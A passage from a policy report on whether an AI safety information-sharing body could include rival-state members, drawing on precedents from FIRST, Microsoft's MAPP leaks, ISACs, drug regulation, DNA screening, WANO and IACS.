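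Being based in a neutral country could still help an AI safety body recruit Chinese companies, which might trust a Swiss organisation more than one in Washington. It would do much less to expand what American members could tell those companies, because a body circulating secret warnings from Geneva would face nearly the same export rules as one doing so from San Francisco.

### Russian maintainers and the Linux kernel

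The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can read its code, but maintainers decide which changes to accept in each area. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the project's leaders, removed about a dozen people with Russian connections from the list of maintainers. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided enough documentation.

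Many developers were angry that nobody had explained the decision. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse it and added that, as a Finn, he would not support Russian aggression. James Bottomley, another senior developer, then apologised for how the project had handled the matter and explained that, for legal reasons, people could not be maintainers if their employer was under Treasury sanctions or owned by a sanctioned company.

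The law was the main reason for the decision, but the project's silence made it look like a political purge, and Torvalds's remark about Russia added to that impression. The lawyers may also have been cautious about whom to remove, since the project never published the evidence for each person.

Huawei's engineers were not among those removed, because their employer was on the Entity List, which doesn't restrict published code. Treasury sanctions also cover services, so a body can't avoid them by publishing its code. An AI safety body that publishes its standards could work with Zhipu on a committee today, but might have to remove it if Treasury sanctioned the company.

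### Do rivals capture standards?

Another objection to rival members is that they might take over the standards. If Chinese companies filled the committees and voted together, they could write rules that favoured their own products or suited their government. In its 2024 rule, BIS mentioned efforts by adversarial countries to coordinate and subsidise work in international standards bodies. China has a national strategy to increase its influence on standards, and its local governments have paid companies for contributing to them.

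Chinese companies have become more influential. Huawei is one of the largest contributors to mobile phone standards. In 2016 it campaigned for 5G to use polar codes, a Turkish professor's method of correcting errors in radio signals. The standards group chose polar codes for the channel that carries control signals and a competing method, which Qualcomm supported, for the data itself. This was a big success for Huawei, but it did not give the company control of the standard.

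The vote also showed that Chinese companies face pressure to support each other. Lenovo had preferred the competing method in an earlier round, partly because of its own patents. When Chinese internet users found out in 2018, they accused the company of being unpatriotic, and its founder had to defend it publicly. A Chinese member of an AI safety body might similarly find it hard to vote against Alibaba or Zhipu. But Lenovo had at first voted in its own interest, as most companies do.

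Chinese proposals have also failed when enough other members objected. In 2006 the International Organization for Standardization rejected WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks, in favour of IEEE's version. From 2019 Huawei and several Chinese partners promoted New IP, a redesign of the internet's protocols, at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Western governments and internet engineers argued that New IP would make it easier for states to control the internet, and the agency didn't adopt it.

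Chinese companies have had more success in areas where fewer Western companies take part. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing facial recognition standards at the same UN agency. Developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as policy, so the proposals could affect how governments use surveillance. The risk of capture is more serious in these areas, and it grows when American companies don't take part.

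The number of proposals or committee seats is a poor measure of influence. Subsidies reward companies for submitting proposals regardless of quality, and a seat may give a company little control. In 2017, for example, Wael Diab, then a senior director at Huawei, became the first chair of the AI committee that the International Organization for Standardization runs with its electrical counterpart. He could guide discussions but couldn't dictate the result, because national delegations voted on the standards and the American National Standards Institute ran the secretariat.

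If one or two Chinese companies joined the Forum's six American members, the Americans could outvote them on every standard. Delay is a more realistic worry than capture, especially if decisions needed everyone's agreement. Chinese developers play down thresholds for stopping a dangerous release in their own commitments, and a Chinese member could block such a threshold. An American member with a model to launch could also block it.

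## What happened when cybersecurity groups had members from rival states?

Cybersecurity groups have usually kept members from rival states until a law, a war or a suspected leak forced a decision. FIRST, the worldwide forum of incident response teams, suspended Huawei in 2019 and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. Neither suspension followed a known leak. Microsoft, which warns security companies about flaws before it releases patches, expelled a Chinese company for a leak in 2012. It kept working with other Chinese companies but began giving them less detail in 2025.

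Cybersecurity groups are the closest comparison to sharing information about AI flaws, because the same message can help both defenders and attackers. A security company that learns how to break into Windows can write a rule that blocks the attack, but a spy who reads the same message can carry it out. A warning about a new jailbreak can likewise help AI companies block it and attackers use it.

A fix to an AI model can spread faster than a Windows patch, which many customers take weeks to install. When OpenAI fixes a model that runs on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once, so the dangerous period may be shorter. For an open model, that period may never end, because people can keep using the old copy.

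### The Traffic Light Protocol

Most cybersecurity groups mark each message with a label that tells recipients how far they may pass it on. A British government centre created this system, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), in 1999, and FIRST took charge of standardising it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The current version, which FIRST (2022) made authoritative that August, has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

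| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation only |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

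Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the sender chooses a message's sharing label and can add further restrictions. A recipient needs the sender's explicit permission to share the message more widely.

The labels prevent a lot of accidental leaks but, like confidentiality agreements, they can't override a legal duty to hand information over. A RED label would only reduce the number of people who had the information.

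### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, began in 1990 after an attack by a computer worm. By 2019 it had 492 teams in 92 countries, according to Fierce Telecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. The teams belong to companies, governments and universities, and tell each other about attacks and flaws. FIRST also helps responders find each other, so that a bank in Brazil, for example, knows whom to call about an attack from a server in Korea.

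Huawei joined FIRST in 2010. *Huawei Suspended From Global Forum Aimed at Combating Cybersecurity Breaches* (Isaac, 2019) reported on 18 September 2019 that FIRST had suspended the company. According to a memo to members, described in China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*, FIRST acted on legal advice after the US government changed its export rules in August. That month, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List and published an opinion on sharing technology with listed companies in standards bodies. These rules bind FIRST directly because it is an American non-profit.

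FIRST said it regretted the suspension and would work with Huawei and BIS to resolve the problem. Its representative Chris Gibson wanted governments to limit the effect of sanctions on incident responders. TechNode (2019) warned that Huawei's users could be at risk without the intelligence that FIRST's members share. Huawei didn't comment.

American companies could still warn Huawei about flaws in its own equipment. The temporary licence that BIS had issued in May also allowed this, and BIS made a narrow version of that permission permanent in 2020. But Huawei no longer heard what FIRST's members told each other about other companies' products or attacks in progress.

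The U.S. Department of Commerce withdrew its August 2019 opinion in June 2020, when it eased the rules for standards work with Huawei. Huawei did not get back into FIRST, probably because the change didn't cover confidential warnings. Its entry in the directory of TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams, was last updated in November 2025 and lists it as outside FIRST since 2 September 2019. TF-CSIRT declined to accredit Huawei's team in August 2020 and December 2024, but the directory doesn't include the reasons. Since 2021 Huawei has been a full member of groups that connect response teams in Africa and the Islamic world.

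FIRST's members include a team backed by the Chinese government, so fear of that government is a poor explanation for Huawei's suspension. Ransomware.live's *8 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, a list from March 2026, takes seven of its eight entries from FIRST. They include Alibaba, Tencent Cloud, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Another is CNCERT/CC, the national emergency team, which receives flaw reports from the industry ministry. Anything FIRST sends to all its members can therefore reach the Chinese government directly.

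Hikvision and Dahua also complicate the legal explanation. Both have been on the Entity List since October 2019, a month after FIRST suspended Huawei, yet both still appear in FIRST's directory. Perhaps FIRST's lawyers became less cautious, or perhaps the two companies receive less than other members do. A directory entry doesn't prove that a team has full access.

### The Russian and Belarusian suspensions

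On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, TF-CSIRT suspended the accreditation of RU-CERT, a Russian response team it had accredited since 2005. FIRST followed in March with a much broader suspension of teams from Russia and Belarus.

CovertAction Magazine, an outlet hostile to American foreign policy, named eight Russian teams, including RU-CERT, the Sberbank subsidiary BI.ZONE, and teams from the central bank, Kaspersky and Rostelecom.

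The industrial security team of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, joined FIRST in November 2020 after what Kaspersky's *First things first* (2020) called a "rigorous assessment". On 28 March 2022, Kaspersky (2022) said FIRST had sent it a letter announcing a temporary suspension. The company publicly objected that the decision hurt the whole industry by calling into question "the fundamental principle of trust", and said that security experts had long cooperated impartially across borders.

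FIRST's reasons are harder to establish here than in Huawei's case. Sanctions explain part of the decision, since the United States had banned almost all transactions with Russia's central bank on 28 February and had also restricted Sberbank. But Kaspersky faced no comparable American sanctions at the time. Suspending every team from two countries was simpler than checking who owned each one, and some members may no longer have wanted to share warnings with Russian teams during the war. FIRST suspended the teams based on their country, regardless of their conduct as members.

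The suspension is apparently still in force. In July 2026, Ransomware.live's *23 CSIRTs / CERTs in Russian Federation* still used FIRST's entries for the same eight teams, but did not show whether they had regained access. TF-CSIRT still lists RU-CERT as suspended. If FIRST treats the other teams the same way, they are suspended members and could return without reapplying.

Western responders lost contacts in a country where many ransomware gangs operate. It is unclear how much those contacts had helped, and individual engineers can still email each other. The responders also lost a member, Kaspersky, that might investigate hackers others would not. In 2015 it exposed a sophisticated hacking group, widely linked to the NSA, that American security companies had less reason to pursue.

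### The leak from Microsoft's programme in 2012

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has run since 2008. Security companies that join have no vote, so they are closer to associates than to full members. They sign a confidentiality agreement and typically learn about flaws two weeks before "Patch Tuesday", Microsoft's monthly release of fixes, according to shirohardware's *Microsoft reportedly cuts China's early access to bug disclosures, PoC exploit code* (2025). This gives them time to write rules that detect and block attacks, so customers have some protection while they test and install the patch.

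On 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, which lets people control a Windows computer from elsewhere. Within days, code that used the flaw to crash computers appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own test data in the code. He had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws and reports them to developers. The Initiative denied leaking anything. SecurityWeek reported that the code also contained markers used by Microsoft's response centre.

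Microsoft (2012) acknowledged that the code appeared to match what it had sent its MAPP partners. In May, Microsoft announced that one partner, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech, had breached its confidentiality agreement (*MAPP Update*, 2012). Microsoft removed DPTech from the programme and said it had tightened its controls.

This is the only case in which Microsoft publicly identified a Chinese partner as the source of a leak. Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or exactly what DPTech had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. It did not accuse the Chinese government. The patch was already out when the code appeared, so the leak mainly endangered customers who had not yet installed the patch.

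### Suspicions over the 2021 Exchange attacks

In early 2021 hackers used several previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to break into tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-backed group it called Hafnium for the first attacks. On 23 February Microsoft sent some MAPP partners code that demonstrated the flaws. A much larger wave of attacks began around 28 February, and the company released patches on 2 March.

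The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Microsoft was investigating a leak, because some of the hackers' tools resembled the code it had sent out. About 80 companies belonged to MAPP at the time, roughly ten of them Chinese. Bloomberg later reported that Microsoft suspected at least two of the Chinese companies.

Researchers traced the first attacks to early January, seven weeks before Microsoft told its partners anything, so a leak from MAPP can't explain how the attacks began. A leak could explain why so many other groups joined in just before the patches were released, though hackers can also share or sell an attack among themselves. Microsoft did not publicly name a culprit, and the Chinese companies stayed in the programme.

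### SharePoint and the limits of 2025

The next suspected leak concerned SharePoint, software that organisations use to share documents. The timing is most of the evidence:

- **May 2025.** Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel, demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin. He won $100,000, and Microsoft received the details.
- **24 June, 3 July and 7 July.** Microsoft told MAPP partners about the flaws, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest.
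- **7 July.** Hackers began attacking SharePoint servers, within hours of the last notice, as MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* noted.
- **8 July.** Microsoft released a patch, but hackers found a way around it, according to ProPublica.
- **20 July.** Microsoft started releasing stronger patches.

The Dutch company Eye Security counted about 400 victims. Windows Central reported that they included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft attributed attacks to two groups linked to the Chinese government and a third based in China. It also investigated whether MAPP had leaked, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

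An attack the day before a patch is suspicious, but it doesn't identify a source. The hackers might have found the flaw independently, or someone else who knew about the contest entry might have leaked it. They could also have worked out how to get around the first patch without a leak, by comparing it with the old code. When Microsoft changed the programme that summer, it named no company as the source.

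The change took effect in July and became public on 20 August. It applies to companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a Microsoft spokesperson said (Bloomberg Tax, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). These companies no longer get proof-of-concept code, which shows how a flaw can be exploited. They get only a general written description, reportedly at the same time as the patch (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025).

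Microsoft's test depends on a country's law, so Microsoft didn't have to prove that any particular company had leaked. The test is obviously aimed at China's 48-hour reporting rule, but its broad wording could also cover the European Union, which makes manufacturers report some flaws that attackers are exploiting. Microsoft presumably doesn't intend to cut off European companies. An AI body that copied the test would need to specify which reporting duties counted, such as a duty to report unfixed flaws to an agency with ties to state hackers.

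FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) linked the cutoff to China's routine use of flaws in Microsoft products against federal targets. That record makes it reasonable to limit access even without proof of a leak. But Microsoft had issued roughly 200 monthly releases since MAPP began, and only three suspected leaks through Chinese members are publicly known. Others may have gone undetected, though, and one serious leak can affect hundreds of organisations.

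### How sector groups choose their members

Companies in the same industry also share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, known as ISACs. Their American members have some antitrust protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 when it is in force. ISACs differ widely in whom they admit:

| Group | Who can join | Test of nationality or ownership |
|---|---|---|
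| FS-ISAC (finance) | Mainly regulated financial firms and their trade associations | None in its operating rules, though the two lowest fee tiers are for North America only |
| IT-ISAC (technology) | Technology companies worldwide | Only American companies at first; now open to foreign ones |
| EU Space ISAC | Private companies in the space sector | Must be based, managed and active in the EU or Norway, and free of outside control |

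FS-ISAC makes up for its broad membership by controlling how each message is shared. Its *Operating Rules* treat information as AMBER unless the sender chooses another label, and alerts leave out the name of the company that reported the problem. The group can limit an alert to members in certain regions. It shares a member's information with government agencies only with that member's permission, and it keeps financial regulators off its channels unless their staff need the information for purposes such as protecting their own systems.

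The rules also require a member that receives a subpoena to try to warn FS-ISAC before complying, "to the extent allowed by law", so that the group can go to court. The clause would help little against a secret order in either country.

IT-ISAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the group dropped its American-only rule because the threat is global. The American-led group belongs to FIRST, a forum that includes China's national response team. It sends other FIRST members a daily report based on public sources but keeps more sensitive material among its own members.

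The EU Space ISAC screens companies most strictly. *Terms of Reference EU Space Information Sharing and Analysis Centre* (2024), by the EU's space agency, EUSPA, defines control as the ability to exercise "decisive influence" over a company, directly or through other companies. A satellite maker in Munich could not join if it had a controlling Chinese or American owner. Each member's representative must be an EU or Norwegian citizen. The European Commission and EUSPA can remove a company that stops meeting the criteria, for example after a foreign takeover. The board can still invite an outsider to listen to a meeting or give a presentation.

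A strict membership test can let members speak more freely. ND-ISAC, the American defence group, admits companies with a link to the US defence sector, according to its *Who Can Join?*. Its members generally attach their names to the threat information they share, whereas FS-ISAC removes names by default. Knowing who sent a report helps the recipient judge it and ask questions. An AI body that admitted Chinese companies might have to give up some of that openness, even among its American members.

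### What defenders lost

A group that suspends a member loses that member's warnings, and the suspension can also hurt the member's customers. Huawei sells equipment to phone companies across Europe, Africa and Asia, so its dispute with the US government hurt those companies too. They could do little about it because they couldn't quickly replace a national phone network.

Giving members less detail is a milder measure. A Chinese security company still learns that a flaw exists and which product has it, but without working code, it has to reconstruct the attack before it can test whether its rule blocks the attack. Maarten Van Horenbeeck, a Microsoft manager, said in 2012 that technical details helped defenders write "more effective and accurate signatures in a shorter timeframe", as quoted by Softpedia. Chinese customers now get some of that protection later, and so may foreign companies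 that use Chinese security software in their offices in China. Hackers who take over these customers' computers can use them to attack others abroad.

Delay makes the problem worse because hackers study a patch as soon as it comes out. A security company that first receives a description of the flaw that day has no head start on them. Neither Microsoft nor FIRST has published an estimate of how many extra attacks its restrictions allowed, so outsiders can't tell whether the restrictions prevented more harm than they caused.

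Withholding details could do more harm in AI. Microsoft patches Windows itself, so a security company that hears about a flaw late only loses time to prepare temporary protection. But Alibaba has to repair its own Qwen models, and the repair would take longer if an American company withheld the details of a hijacking method that also worked on Qwen. Withholding details also probably protects less than it did in 2025, because models that are good at finding flaws can help an attacker turn a general description into a working attack.

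## What do safety groups in medicine, nuclear power and shipping show?

When governments allowed it, safety groups in older industries have kept members from rival states for decades, even through a war. China's drug regulator helps run the main international body for medicine guidelines, and the Chinese company BGI joined a group that screens orders for dangerous DNA. Nuclear operators kept Russian plants in their association after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ship classification societies expelled the Russian member of their association about two weeks after the invasion but still have a Chinese member.

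### Drug guidelines and China's regulator

Since 1990 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) has written guidelines on how companies should test, manufacture and monitor medicines. Without them, a company might have to repeat an animal study because American and Japanese regulators wanted it done differently. Experts from regulators and industry draft each guideline together, "working side-by-side" according to a description quoted in The Pharma Letter's *Joining ICH, China FDA embraces global community of regulators* (2017). Only the regulators can approve the final text, which they then apply in their own countries.

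China's drug regulator joined ICH in June 2017, bringing it to 14 members, eight of them regulators. According to FDAnews' *China Joins ICH as Full Regulatory Member, Pledges to Implement Guidelines*, the regulator promised to gradually bring Chinese companies and research institutions into line with ICH's standards. The US government supported the move. PharmTech's *China Joins ICH Global Harmonization Efforts* reported that Theresa Mullin, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), expressed the agency's appreciation after a trip to China.

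China started applying five of the guidelines in February 2018, according to GaBI Online's *China adopts ICH guidelines and collaborates with UK*. That June, members elected its regulator to the committee that manages ICH (ICH, 2018), and they re-elected it in 2021 and 2024. Taiwan's regulator became a member at the same meeting, according to the Taiwan Food and Drug Administration's *A breakthrough for TFDA International pharmaceutical collaboration* (2018). Beijing keeps Taiwan out of many international organisations, but both regulators have belonged to ICH at the same time.

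Drug companies take part in ICH through trade associations. Thousands of companies make medicines, too many for each to send someone to every meeting. An association also makes it harder for one company to write a guideline around its own product. Brennan (2017) reported in *ICH Offers Updates on New Members, Progress on Guidelines* that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an American industry group, had joined at ICH's previous meeting.

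Disputes over a company's nationality then happen inside the associations. In March 2024 the Chinese drug manufacturer WuXi AppTec left BIO, an American association, after members of Congress accused WuXi of working with the Chinese military, which it denied. BIO had just dropped its opposition to a bill aimed at WuXi and several other Chinese companies. The Chinese government kept its seat on ICH's management committee.

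An AI version of ICH might bring together government testing agencies from both countries, with the Frontier Model Forum and a Chinese industry alliance representing the companies. But drug companies have to follow the guidelines that regulators adopt because regulators can refuse to approve a medicine, whereas AI companies don't need an American agency's approval to release a frontier model. Drug companies also gain from common tests because one set of results helps them sell in several countries. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a common safety test wouldn't win them Chinese customers.

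### Shared audits after the heparin deaths

In late 2007, American patients began having severe allergic reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. The FDA linked 81 deaths to the contaminated drug, though it couldn't prove that contamination had caused each one. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had apparently added a cheap substance that passed for heparin in the standard tests. Chinese officials disputed that this substance had caused the deaths. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that made the active ingredient, because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name.

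Drug companies set up Rx-360 in 2009 to check their suppliers better. Several companies often buy from the same supplier, and each used to send its own inspectors. Rx-360's *About the Joint Audit Program* describes a scheme in which they can share the cost of one audit by an outside auditor. Rx-360 manages the process until the supplier has dealt with any problems found, and other companies can buy a licence to use the report.

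Sharing an audit takes some negotiation. In Rx-360's *Supplier Case Study 2024* (2025), a supplier said that one of the companies paying for an audit tried to widen its scope a week before it began, which led to further talks between the supplier, Rx-360 and that company. The supplier still called its relationship with Rx-360 "invaluable", though this appeared in Rx-360's own publicity. Companies from rival states would have even more reason to agree in advance on what an auditor could look at.

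Competitors that discuss a shared supplier could also use the meetings to fix the price they pay it. Rx-360 therefore asked the FTC for guidance before it started. Fierce Pharma's *FTC green-lights Rx-360 supplier audits* reported that the FTC was satisfied because members didn't need to exchange competitively significant information and the programme had safeguards against misuse. A month later, Rx-360 published standards for auditing makers of active ingredients, according to CPhI Online's *Rx-360 publishes audit standards*. Each buyer should still decide for itself whether to drop a supplier that does badly in an audit.

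Rx-360 has more than 130 member organisations from around the world, according to its *Media Kit* (2025). Suppliers can join too, for a fee of $6,957, according to its *Member Prospectus* (2026). It is unclear whether any members are Chinese. That matters less than it would for the Frontier Model Forum, because a Chinese factory can agree to an audit without joining, and its customers can insist on one.

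Western banks and hospitals could copy this by paying for one joint audit of a Chinese model that they all use. But drug companies can press suppliers to accept audits because a supplier that refuses loses sales. Alibaba may earn nothing when a hospital downloads one of its open models, so it may have little to lose by refusing. The hospital's auditor could still test the model but might not get to see how Alibaba had trained it.

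### Screening orders for dangerous DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, usually for medical or biological research. A customer could also order part of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) to apply a common screening procedure. Members compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. The founders said in *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

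One of the five was GenScript, which has had its research and manufacturing headquarters in Nanjing, China, since 2004, according to its *Gene Synthesis Service Handbook* (2022). By April 2017 the consortium had added BGI's gene synthesis company, part of China's best-known genomics group (International Gene Synthesis Consortium, 2017). The consortium was by then an American non-profit corporation.

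The US government has since restricted several BGI companies. The Commerce Department put two of them on the Entity List in 2020 over the repression of Uyghurs, and added others in 2023, including BGI Research, over the risk that their genetic work would aid Chinese government surveillance. BGI denied the accusations. A law passed in December 2025 also limits federal purchases from biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes BGI. Neither the listings nor the law forbids a private group from having BGI as a member, but it is unclear whether BGI still belongs to the IGSC. GenScript has attracted suspicion too, and a House committee asked for an intelligence briefing on it in 2024, but that request isn't a legal restriction.

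BGI Research has kept working on international standards since it was added to the Entity List. BGI (2024) announced that BGI Research had helped lead the development of the first international standard for synthetic genes, which came out a year after the listing. Because the standard is public, this is the kind of work that export rules restrict least.

DNA screening is the closest of these cases to AI misuse. A customer refused by one company can try another, so every company that screens has an interest in its competitors screening too. Most of what they need to share is a procedure, which they can publish. The exception is a newly discovered way around the screening. Microsoft researchers found one when they used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They worked with screening companies on a fix before publishing in October 2025 and restricted access to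 the most sensitive data. A Chinese member would have needed that fix as much as an American one, but the details behind it could also have helped someone make a toxin.

The comparison doesn't hold for open models. GenScript can keep DNA from a customer by refusing the order, but a developer that releases an open model has no orders to refuse. The consortium's method would work much better for companies that keep their models on their own servers, as the leading American ones do.

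### The nuclear operators' association

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is the best precedent for admitting rivals to a body that checks its members. It held its first meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine and six months before the fall of the Berlin Wall. Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity company, told the meeting it was sad "that we have needed accidents to persuade us". Nearly all of the world's 150 nuclear plant operators, in 31 countries, gathered there to sign WANO's charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*.

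Nuclear operators had selfish reasons to cooperate, because an accident at a badly run plant in one country could lead to the closure of well-run plants in another. The Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe and turned people against nuclear power even in countries with quite different reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and the country had shut all its reactors by 1990.

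One of WANO's first projects sent staff from every Soviet nuclear plant to visit Western plants, and Western staff to visit every Soviet plant. WANO completed these visits within two years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. Many plants then set up lasting partnerships with plants their staff had visited.

#### Regional centres and confidential reviews

WANO's head office is in London, and it has a smaller support office in Shanghai. Operators join one or more of its four regional centres, in Moscow, Paris, Atlanta and Tokyo, because of location or expertise. WANO's *Governance and structure* lists three people who represent the Moscow Centre on the main governing board, including the head of Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's nuclear plants, and the chairman of the Chinese operator JNPC. Another Chinese executive represents the Tokyo Centre.

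Operators report accidents and near misses to their regional centre, which checks that each report is clear and complete and then passes it to all members. If WANO notices a pattern, it can recommend that every plant take action. It issued one such recommendation six days after the Fukushima disaster began in 2011, and within two months all the world's other nuclear plants had sent detailed responses, according to the World Nuclear Association.

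WANO also reviews each plant every four years. Experienced staff from other operators visit, watch how people work and tell the plant's managers what to improve. The first review took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992, according to WANO, and every commercial plant had received at least one by the end of 2009. The results are confidential, so managers can admit a weakness without making it public. If they ignore a serious finding, reviewers return, write a special report and may eventually confront the company's board.

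WANO has little power beyond that. It copied an American group, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which gives every plant a rating that affects its insurance premiums. If a company in the American group doesn't fix its problems, the heads of all the other utilities also hear about it. WANO can't match this pressure across so many legal systems.

The reviews are confidential, so it is hard to tell how well they work. The operator of Fukushima belonged to WANO, which afterwards said the disaster "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted "gaps" in its activities. WANO had focused on how people ran plants and mostly left out plant design. After the disaster, its members extended the reviews to cover some design matters and preparations for severe accidents. Accidents have become rarer since 1989, but better equipment and stricter regulators also contributed.

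#### Russian members since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both countries' nuclear operators belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) through its Moscow Centre. Russian troops occupied Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, in early March. On 31 March the Ukrainian operator Energoatom announced that all its plants were moving to the Paris Centre (Interfax (2022)). It had already arranged in 2019 for Paris to handle its reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. Chernobyl, which no longer produces electricity, followed in July, as Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) reported. The regional centres let Ukraine stop dealing with the Moscow Centre without leaving WANO or demanding Russia's expulsion.

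WANO's board resolved in October 2022 to keep any member plant from becoming isolated from the industry. It renewed the promise in *Written resolution of World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2024), which said that military activity near Zaporizhzhia and Russia's Kursk plant posed an "unacceptable risk to nuclear safety". The text blamed neither side by name. It would have been hard to get both Russian and Ukrainian operators to support one that did.

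Russian plants kept their membership but lost some of its benefits. The director of the Moscow Centre, Аксёнов (2022), in *Роль ВАО АЭС по обеспечению безопасности атомной энергетики в современных условиях*, listed four difficulties that December:

- Specialists from Russia, Belarus and Iran couldn't travel freely to other countries and plants.
- There were limits on exchanging information.
- The centre had trouble bringing in experts from WANO's other regions.
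- It struggled to make and receive payments.

The centre coped by holding more events online, choosing experts who faced no travel bans and sending them through third countries. It also looked for a suitable bank for each payment and sometimes offset debts so that no money had to move.

Recent activity suggests that Russian plants now deal mostly with operators from friendly or neutral countries. Russian and Chinese experts did a follow-up review of Russia's floating nuclear plant, according to Rosatom Newsletter. According to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair*, the Moscow Centre held a meeting in April 2026 on repair documents at a Russian plant, with staff from Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus. A Russian plant can still learn from these visitors. But WANO's founders particularly wanted Soviet and Western staff to see each other's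 plants, and that probably happens much less now.

The war also limited WANO's work at Zaporizhzhia. WANO's chief executive said in 2022 that he would normally have sent reviewers at once, but that they couldn't go until WANO could be sure of their safety (World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments run, did get in.

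China's position in WANO is more comfortable. CGN, one of its biggest nuclear operators, has been on the US Entity List since 2019, accused of trying to get American nuclear technology for military use, but its plants have stayed in WANO. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation will host WANO's 2028 general meeting in Shanghai, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026).

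Rivals can still exploit a safety forum for commercial ends. RUSI's *In Nuclear Organisations, Russia Continues to Wield Outsized Influence*, by Dolzikova and Watling, examined a separate group in which national regulators compare reviews of new reactor designs. The group's members included Russia, China and several of Russia's existing or potential customers, and a Russian official chaired it. Based on correspondence they had seen, Dolzikova and Watling reported that Russia used the group to build trust in reactors it wanted to export and to learn about Chinese designs. They thought Russia should remain a member because nuclear accidents can affect other countries, but they also thought other countries should reconsider its leadership roles.

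#### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear operators rarely compete across borders. An American power station doesn't lose customers when a Chinese one runs better, so its engineers can explain how they fixed a pump without helping a competitor. OpenAI and Alibaba, by contrast, can both sell to the same company in Singapore. Reports about pumps and tired staff are also of limited use to an attacker, who could use a working jailbreak immediately.

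Nuclear reviewers can also learn a lot without seeing secret technology, because they mainly study how people operate a plant. Reviewers for an AI body could likewise ask who at a Chinese developer can stop a release and how quickly staff respond to reported flaws, without seeing the model's weights or training methods. They would learn less about whether the model itself was dangerous.

### Why the ship classifiers expelled Russia

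A classification society checks that a ship's hull is strong enough and that its engines and steering work. Ports, insurers and shipowners rely on its certificates. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) sets minimum technical requirements for its members, which together certify more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage (Insurance Journal, 2022). The China Classification Society, which is part of the Chinese state, has been a member of IACS since 1988.

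The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping had been a member of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) for more than 50 years when Russia invaded Ukraine. On 11 March 2022 the IACS council withdrew the register's membership with immediate effect. Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register's membership of IACS* (2022) reproduces a statement in which the council cited outside legal advice and sanctions in Britain, where IACS is based. ENGINE's *International classification council revokes Russian membership* (2022) reports that the EU had imposed its own sanctions on the register earlier that week.

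The expulsion required votes from three quarters of the members. In Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's *International Association of Classification Societies has taken an illegitimate decision to withdraw* (2022), the register complained that the chair had proposed it only a day earlier, in breach of the association's rules, and that some members had objected. It also said the council had accepted the register's competence and commitment to safety. This is the expelled member's account, but the council's own statement didn't accuse it of bad work either, so the decision seems to have been about sanctions.

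IACS later gave itself a clearer basis for such decisions. Since May 2025, its *Charter* (2025) has let the council act if keeping a member would pose "a significant risk to IACS due to external factors such as sanction regulations". An expelled member can appeal to a panel of three independent adjudicators. An AI body could adopt a similar clause before admitting anyone, which would be fairer than inventing a procedure during a crisis.

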